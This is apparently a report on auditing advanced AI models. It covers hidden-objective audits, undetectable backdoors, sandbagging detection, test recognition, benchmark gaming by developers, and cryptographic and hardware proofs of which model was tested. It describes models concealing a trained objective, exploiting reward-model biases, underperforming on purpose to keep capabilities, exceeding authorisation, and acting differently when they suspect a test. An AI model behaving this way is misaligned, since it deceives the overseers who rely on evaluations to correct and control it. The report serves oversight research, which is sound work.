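Researchers can test how much deeper access helps by planting a secret in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic.

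Their secret concerned a common method of training, in which a second AI system, called a reward model, scores a language model's answers and the language model learns to get high scores. Reward models make mistakes, so a language model could learn to exploit the mistakes instead of helping its users. The researchers produced a model that did this in three steps:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
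2. They trained it to exploit some of these biases in its answers.
3. They trained it not to reveal this objective when users asked about it.

The finished model also exploited biases that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggested that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, not just some odd habits.

Four teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden objective. They knew nothing about the objective or the training. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

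The successful teams used unusual prompts to bring out strange behaviour and sparse autoencoders to look for features connected with it. They also searched the training data, where the invented documents about reward models offered an explanation for the behaviour.

The result fits the view that evaluators need deeper access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a 25% chance that it was the team with the least access. The experiment also favoured anyone who could search the training data, because the invented documents practically described the secret. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, its training data probably wouldn't describe that objective so directly.

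Marks and colleagues then tried eight techniques themselves, this time knowing what they were looking for. In one of the most revealing, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's, and it revealed information about the biases that it would have concealed as the assistant. This technique didn't require access to the model's internals, but ordinary chat products don't usually allow it. Evaluators can therefore gain from more control over a model's inputs even if they never see its weights.

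Later in 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent they had built to investigate other models. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, moves from one planted secret to 14 behaviours, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour using several training methods, producing 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. They then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour with each set.

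The investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used another AI model to generate many varied prompts. White-box tools sometimes helped. But several tools that produced useful evidence when researchers tested them separately did not make the investigator more successful, perhaps because it used them too little or misread the results. The investigator also found it easier to investigate models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents than models that had learned it from example conversations. This result supports the suspicion that the 2025 experiment was easier than a real case would be.

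*AuditBench* measured what one AI investigator could do with the tools of early 2026. Human experts, or an investigator with better tools, might learn more from the weights. An evaluator who wants to train away a model's refusals also still needs white-box access or something close to it. But an evaluator who is negotiating with a developer today and has a few weeks to look for hidden behaviour should probably ask first for full control over the prompts and a large number of runs.

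### What an auditor takes for granted

Access varies so much that a reader who knows only that a company passed an audit knows very little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they provide and how little they rely on the company's word.

- **AAL-1** takes the most for granted. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system. The best current practice reaches this level, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI.
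- **AAL-2** still accepts some of the company's statements, but the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** makes fewer assumptions again and examines the company's systems and internal processes more fully, but falls short of ruling out serious deception.
- **AAL-4** does not assume that the company is honest. The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter to the conclusions.

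Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot audits to change this. The access described above suggests why. An auditor who allows for a dishonest company has to establish that the records are complete, that the weights are the ones in use and that the company isn't running another model elsewhere. The auditor can't establish any of this just by reading what the company chooses to supply. The auditor would also need staff whom the company could trust with its most sensitive secrets, and would have to keep watching for changes after the main examination.

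### Flaws that inspection cannot find

Even an auditor with the complete model and all its training data could miss a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's answer by altering the input slightly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. They prove that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find.

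Their first method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If *h* is the honest classifier, the trainer delivers a different one, *h*′:

- *h*′(*x*) = the answer the trainer wants, if the input *x* contains a valid signature;
- *h*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*) otherwise.

The signature can be hidden in details that nobody would notice, such as the last digits of the numbers in a loan application. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which *h* and *h*′ differ. If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a trillion random tests would find the backdoor with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

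Someone who read the program would see the signature check, so this method defeats only black-box testing. The second method also defeats white-box inspection, for certain simple kinds of network. These networks start with a layer of random numbers that training never changes, and learn only how to combine that layer's outputs. The malicious trainer picks the "random" numbers from a subtly skewed distribution, then trains the rest in the normal way on unaltered data. Knowing the skew, the trainer can work out which small changes to an input will flip the answer. Even with the whole network and its training data, an inspector can do essentially no better than guess whether the backdoor is there, unless they can solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

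The proof assumes that the trainer is malicious and chooses the random numbers, that inspectors have limited computing power, and that the cryptographic problems are hard to solve. The white-box result also covers only certain classifiers that are far simpler than a large language model. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to deeper networks and language models, but they needed stronger cryptographic assumptions. They also had to scramble the model's program, and an auditor could object to that step.

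The proof is not evidence that any developer has planted such a backdoor. Accidental flaws aren't cryptographically hidden, and careless attackers leave traces. Tlaie and Farrell describe white-box methods that look for hidden triggers by measuring how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes. Under the theorem, these methods could still work against ordinary backdoors, but there can be no general guarantee, so an auditor can't certify that a model is free of backdoors just because a thorough inspection found none.

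It may still be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for some cases in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). In a simplified version of their idea, the user knows that the correct answers follow a linear rule *f*, though not which one. Then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. To find *f*(*x*), the user picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random by itself, so any trigger hidden in *x* no longer works. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this procedure gives a wrong answer at most about 2% of the time. A majority vote over five repetitions, each with a new *r*, is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

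To remove a backdoor's effects this way, the user needs only black-box access and never learns whether there was a backdoor. But the method works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover linear and polynomial rules and one broader class of functions. Nobody knows a rule of this kind for good medical advice or working software. An auditor worried about a planted backdoor in a language model would need evidence about its training, including whether the random numbers came from a source the developer could not control.

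## When the model or its maker games the test

An evaluator with all the access it wants can still draw the wrong conclusion from a test it ran correctly. The developer may have tuned the model or the test conditions to get a good result. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. Both problems are hardest to notice when the model passes, because no one then has a reason to look further.

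### What a clean result shows

The limit of about 3/*n* on an agent's rate of cheating after *n* clean runs applies to any kind of failure. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 1,000 clean trials, then, the model might still fail up to 0.3% of the time, though the true rate may well be zero. If people use it ten million times a day, that could mean up to 30,000 failures a day. To bring that limit down to one a day, the evaluator would need 30 million clean trials.

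The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests fall well short of this. It cites a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system. If a chatbot answers a thousand exam questions without a failure, we still can't infer a limit on how often it gives bad advice in a long conversation with someone in distress.

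If the model can tell tests from real use, the limit on its failure rate gets weaker still. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, only about 100 of the 1,000 trials show how it behaves in use, so the limit rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the clean trials put no limit on its failures in use. Evaluators rarely know what share of their tests a model recognises.

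OpenAI published a clean result of this kind when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. A drop that large probably reflects a real improvement in situations like those tested. But in the AI Security Institute's hacking simulations, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

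### Auditing a model that its owner can change

How much can an audit establish if the owner is free to change the model afterwards? Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study this mathematically for models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor wants to know the gap between the approval rates of two groups. The rules are as follows:

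1. The owner tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree.
2. The auditor chooses a set of applicants and sees the model's answer for each.
3. The owner may then switch to any other model of the same type, provided that it gives the same answers for those applicants. Otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by asking again.

Suppose the type is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers at all. If the audit covers a share *a* of one group and a share *b* of the other, the theorem states that the gaps still open to the owner span a range of

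2 − (*a* + *b*).

The audit fixes the answers for a share *a* of the first group and a share *b* of the second, but the owner can choose all the others. The first group's approval rate can therefore vary by 1 − *a*, the second's by 1 − *b*, and the gap between them by 2 − *a* − *b*. With no audit, the gap could lie anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2. An audit that covers a tenth of each group reduces the range only to 1.8.

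The formula depends on how many applicants the auditor asks about, not which ones, so a random sample of the same size and mix does as well as any the auditor could choose.

Flexible models are the hardest to audit because their answers to some questions reveal little about their answers to others. If a model approves everyone above a certain income, an auditor can find the cut-off with a few well-chosen questions and then predict all the other answers. A very flexible model can reproduce its old answers for the audited applicants and treat everyone else differently.

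Godinot and colleagues tested this on three datasets with four model families and found that the more flexible models did leave more room for manipulation. The most accurate models were usually fairly easy to audit, but an owner who wanted to evade an audit could pick a more flexible one, in most cases losing less than 1% in accuracy. The researchers conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or else some kind of certificate from the owner.

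The experiments used small models and tabular data, not chatbots. The problem is unlikely to be milder for large language models, because they are far more flexible and any test covers a tiny share of the prompts they might receive. The theorem describes what an owner could do in the worst case and isn't evidence that anyone has done it. It also assumes that the auditor never returns with new questions.

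An owner who can change individual answers during the audit has an even easier task. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit with 400 questions, 200 about each group. The owner needs to change only two answers to hide an excess gap of one percentage point.

The auditor might catch this by including questions to which it already knows the model's usual answer, perhaps because it asked them earlier through the public product. By the paper's formula, 20 such questions would expose the two changes less than 10% of the time, even if the owner couldn't tell which questions they were. The auditor would need about 139 of them, more than a third of the audit, to have an even chance of exposing the changes.

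The paper also describes a real case from outside AI testing, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's public ad library. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scams, although Meta had not started filtering out scams systematically.

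### Llama 4 on a public ranking

In the best-documented AI case, the developer had one version of its model tested and released another. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by the organisation LMArena, shows users two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The score put that version in second place, according to The Decoder (2025), or fifth after an adjustment for style.

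When users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the ordinary version to the ranking. That version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

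In Meta's partial defence, Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the ranking's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not tell readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

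A developer can also improve its ranking without misdescribing any model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Suppose, for illustration, that all 27 were equally good and that each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then, on average, be about 20 points above the versions' true level by luck.

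Companies also received users' prompts from the ranking and could train on them. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor that felt the ranking had treated it unfairly, but they drew on records of about two million comparisons.

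Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not how safe a model is, but the same methods would work on a safety test. A developer could test many versions of a model and report only the best result, or train on similar questions until the model did well on them and perhaps on little else.

### How well models recognise tests

A model may behave differently under test even if its developer did nothing to cause this. To do so, the model must be able to tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model many transcripts and asking which come from tests. They report the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

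In 2025, Needham and colleagues tried this on nine leading models with 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 newer transcripts. They chose the question wording separately for each model, since a question that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones. All three companies have released stronger models since.

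These figures depend heavily on the choice of transcripts. Every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use. Which model wrote the real conversations accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. The two studies used different transcripts, so their figures don't show how fast the ability has grown.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may also fail to notice one unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Evaluators can get a lower bound by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found significantly higher rates in the later Sonnet 5 than in its earlier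 models. It also acknowledged in its report on Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized". The true rate therefore probably lies between the two measurements, which are far apart for many models.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The evidence that models game tests is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. When given hazardous tasks, the models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of episodes that called for a single response and 6% of episodes in which they controlled the robot continuously. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, a test that the model always recognised would miss more than a third of its unsafe behaviour.

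The model's suspicion that it was being tested may not have made it more careful, since the most obviously dangerous tasks could have caused both the suspicion and the care. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

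Experiments that change a model's reasoning directly are better evidence of cause, but their results also conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two such experiments. In one, Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In the other, Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another study, which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that a model can have one without the other. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of recognising a test for each model and each kind of behaviour.

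Apollo Research has twice judged that the problem undermined its own results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Apollo and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests. The news site Transformer reports that, after testing GPT-6 Astra, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

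Apollo could have published either result as reassurance, so both decisions count in its favour. They also mean the public knows less about two important models than a list of passed tests would suggest. Bad results are still more informative than good ones, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test may well misbehave when it doesn't. But bad results also need careful interpretation, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

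### An attempt to catch sandbagging

Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, would be especially damaging in tests for dangerous capabilities. It has already occurred in artificial settings. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed when this helped it pursue a longer-term goal.

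The AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "red team" prepared five models and a "blue team" had to decide which were sandbagging. Two of the models performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was there. The other three were not sandbagging, although two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

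The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. It could also compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be harmless. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was doing | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
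| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Not sandbagging | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Not sandbagging | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Not sandbagging | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The rules rewarded bold answers, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence, but it also misclassified most of the models.

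Reading transcripts misled the team, which found nothing suspicious in Cedar and plenty in the harmless models. For example, the team suspected Yew because it did so badly for its apparent size, but Yew was a copy of the known harmless model with extra layers that did nothing. Changing the prompts to bring out hidden ability was no better, because many prompts improved the harmless models as much as the sandbagging ones.

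The team also used probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. These correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Further training worked best. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Training models not to refuse requests had no such effect. If a model sandbagged on only one task, training it on a different task did not reliably expose the sandbagging.

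Two sandbagging models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often evaluators would succeed. The red team had also trained its models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that began sandbagging by itself might be easier to catch, for instance if it revealed the sandbagging in its written reasoning, or harder if it resisted further training. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. The study shows that a careful team with the full model and several weeks of labour can be confidently wrong, but it doesn't show that detection is hopeless.

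### Training a model to show what it can do

Evaluators who want to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on the task and use the higher score, without having to determine whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, while research on detection continues.

The higher score can overstate what the model was hiding. Oak's password improved its hacking score by only 13 points, much less than the training did. In noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most of the models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. Such a result is weak evidence of what the model could do before. An evaluator also needs a correct solution to the task, which may be hard to find for the most dangerous tasks, and permission to train the model, which developers seldom give outsiders.

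How thorough this work has to be depends on the danger. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes misuse by people from harm that a model might cause by itself. To assess misuse, evaluators need to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a criminal could. This is plausible if they can retrain the model and use a version without safeguards, while the public has only a monitored service. To rule out harm by the model itself, they would have to get close to the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that they have. They propose that regulators make developers state such assumptions openly, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

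### Making tests harder to recognise or prepare for

Tests drawn from real use are harder for a model to recognise, and they make the 3/*n* limit more meaningful. OpenAI researchers proposed a method in 2025 in which evaluators take a real conversation, delete the model's last reply and have the new model write another. The resulting conversation may still contain traces of the original model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, the original model's style still affected whether other models took the conversation for a test. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for the conversations, which are private, and the developer could choose which ones to share. Old conversations also contain few examples of what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.

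Some failures are so rare that they appear only after release. Weidinger and colleagues compare this with medicine, where reports of side effects revealed that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause heart inflammation. This led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. They suggest comparing test results with what happens in use, so that evaluators learn which tests predict what happens after release. Most records of AI use belong to the developer, so outsiders would need a way to check them.

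Unannounced tests make it harder for a developer to prepare. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that regulators currently have to notify a platform before an audit, which gives the platform time to switch to a better-behaved model and switch back afterwards. Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can avoid this by repeating the tests through ordinary accounts at random times. This doesn't work before release, because the developer has to provide the model and so knows who is testing it. Surprising the developer also doesn't help if the model can recognise the test from its content.

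Private test questions, such as Gray Swan's, may stay secret only until their first use, because a developer can in principle record any questions that an evaluator runs on its servers. Evaluators can replace the questions after each use, but this is expensive and makes it harder to compare models over time. They can also mix the real questions with many others and use technical methods to hide which answers count. Godinot and colleagues (2026) show that a developer would then have to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap.

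Secrecy also makes test results harder for readers to judge. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation methods. Outsiders who can't see the questions can't tell whether they were any good, or whether one developer saw them early. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing old questions once it has replaced them, so that others can check its past work.

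## Proving which model was tested and what it scored

Meta's high score for Llama 4 came from a version the public could not download, and this became known only because users grew suspicious. Cryptography can make such a mismatch much easier to detect. It lets a developer and an evaluator tie a score to one exact model and test, and later tie a customer's answer to the same model, without publishing the model or the questions. This does not show that the test was a good one, since software can correctly score a badly chosen test.

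### From a promise to a record

Suppose a developer and an evaluator want outsiders to be able to check that a new model solved 4 of 40 network-attack tasks. Both start with a cryptographic commitment, which they make by publishing a short code computed from a file. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into this code, which is often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single model weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, so someone who has published a code can't swap the file later without being caught. Readers can't work out the file from the code either, unless its contents are easy to guess, such as "yes" or "no". In that case, whoever makes the commitment has to add a long random number to the file before computing the code.

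South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built protocols around such codes. A version that draws on both would run like this:

1. **The developer commits to the model.** It publishes a code for the weights before it sees the test. It then can't switch to weaker weights once it knows the questions.
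2. **The evaluator commits to the test.** The code covers the questions, the settings and the scoring program. The evaluator can't drop awkward questions or move the pass mark after seeing the answers.
3. **The test runs.** The model answers with random numbers that both parties fixed in advance. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so without this rule a developer could repeat each task until the model failed it.
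4. **A proof or signed record ties everything together.** It states that the model with this code scored 4 out of 40 on the test with that code, and the parties enter it in a public log. This rules out an invented score or altered answers.
5. **Users check the model on sale.** The developer supplies evidence that the weights with the published code produced a given answer. It can't pass the test with one model and sell another.

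The protocol leaves some gaps. A developer could commit to 27 versions, test them all and report only the best result, much as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, the log must record each test when it starts, so that a missing result is visible. The code must also cover more than the weights. If it leaves out the hidden instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, the developer can change the product's behaviour without changing the code.

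### Zero-knowledge proofs

The evidence in the last two steps can come from mathematics alone. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its inputs, so a developer can use one to prove what its model answered while keeping the weights secret.

To produce the proof, software breaks the model's calculation into millions of small equations, such as "this number is the product of those two". It encodes all the intermediate values as polynomials and commits to them. Certain polynomials are equal exactly when every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so a checker who compares them at a random point out of 2¹²⁸ would miss an error with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³³. Random masking keeps the values that the checker sees from revealing the weights. In practice,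 the software derives the "random" point from the commitment, so anyone can check the proof later without talking to the developer.

In 2024, South and colleagues showed how to prove which model was tested and what it scored. Their method worked for many kinds of model, but only small ones. Their largest language model had 250,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that include the weights. Proving one inference took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, though checking the proof took less than three seconds. South and colleagues wrote that these time and storage requirements kept the system from being used on the most advanced models.

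Proofs have since become much faster to generate. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports generating one for a model of similar size in 14 seconds on a laptop. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to generate a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters.

In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a routing service secretly substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker tampers with the output. The following figures are from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). On one high-end GPU, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second, so a request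 of 1,024 tokens takes roughly 9 seconds. The proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model.

*Sable* (2026) allows a fairer comparison by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters. zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, and FlashProve took 0.56, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. That is about 54 times less, although newer hardware explains part of the difference.

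FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Few developers would use that much extra GPU time on every customer's question. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concluded in June that such systems could not simply replace ordinary serving, and that remains true with FlashProve.

An evaluation happens once, so the computing time needed to prove it is easier to accept. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would take about ten and a half days to prove a single attempt of 100 million tokens, the largest budget in the AI Security Institute's network tests. The actual time would be longer, because FlashProve's measurements are for short texts and long ones need more calculation per token. A developer with thousands of GPUs could still do it.

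South and colleagues suggest that a company send customers its answers immediately and prove which model produced an answer only if someone asks. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching at least one. A few customers could therefore protect the rest, if the company can't predict who will challenge it. The company would also have to sign its answers, or it could deny having given the one in dispute.

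### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a model's calculation doesn't cover the rest of the test. In a network-attack task, the model types commands and simulated computers respond, so someone still has to establish that those computers worked as described. South and colleagues encountered a simpler version of this problem with programming tests. Proving that a model wrote a piece of code was straightforward, but proving in zero knowledge that the code ran correctly would be much harder.

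Another difficulty is that proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips use decimals that they round at every step. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve and similar systems therefore prove what a whole-number version of the model would answer. On long texts, the two versions' results can diverge, and an honest company might then be unable to prove an answer it really gave.

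Song, an independent researcher, proposes an alternative system that checks random pieces of the calculation as the chip performed it, allowing for a small rounding error in each. It commits the company to its hidden instructions as well as its weights. But at the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the words, and always pass. Lowering this limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

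Song designed the system to catch companies that save money, for example by substituting a smaller model. That substitution changes almost every step, but a developer that wanted to hide a dangerous ability might need to alter only a few words of each answer. Song lists small changes like these among the things the system does not protect against. The system therefore suits customers checking what they paid for better than evaluators checking for danger.

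### Secure hardware

A developer can run the calculation on a chip that provides evidence of which program it loaded, instead of proving the calculation itself. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a code for the program it has loaded and signs that code with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Anyone can check this signature, called a hardware attestation.

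In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer and the evaluator first use the attestation to check which program is running. They then send it the encrypted model and test. The program decrypts both, runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that contains the codes for the model and the test. Later, a customer can send questions to another secure chip, which loads the model only if the model's code matches the one in the public log.

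Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 500 questions from each of three tests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. Most of the difference came from running the secure environment on CPUs, which cost about 22 times as much as a GPU for this work even without the protection. Adding the protection roughly doubled the cost. They expect a version on secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, but did not build one.

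The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version. The compressed model got 51.4% of the questions right in a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on a GPU got 58.9%. A gap of that size could matter in a test for dangerous capabilities. The chip can sign a statement that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but this doesn't show that they have the same abilities.

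Researchers have repeatedly broken secure chips, so attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip maker instead of removing it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers. This makes the result more reliable but gives the model and the test questions more chances to leak. If three chips each had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, an attacker could forge the result on all three only 0.1% of the time, but there would be a 27% chance that at least one chip leaked the model or the questions.

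Secure hardware is probably closer to everyday use than zero-knowledge proofs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing a service based on secure hardware, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published designs. These systems are meant to protect customers' data, but evaluators could use the same equipment. They would also need to read the code that the chip signs, because an attestation shows which program ran but not whether it does anything underhand.

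### Testing a model's identity from its answers

Outsiders can also look for a substitution without the company's help. Changing a language model changes its odds of choosing each token (a word or part of a word). In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the service under test and from a trusted copy of the model. They count how often two answers have the same token in the same position.

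If *P* is the trusted copy and *Q* is the service, their measure of the difference is:

(average matches between two answers from *P*) + (average matches between two answers from *Q*) − 2 × (average matches between an answer from *P* and one from *Q*).

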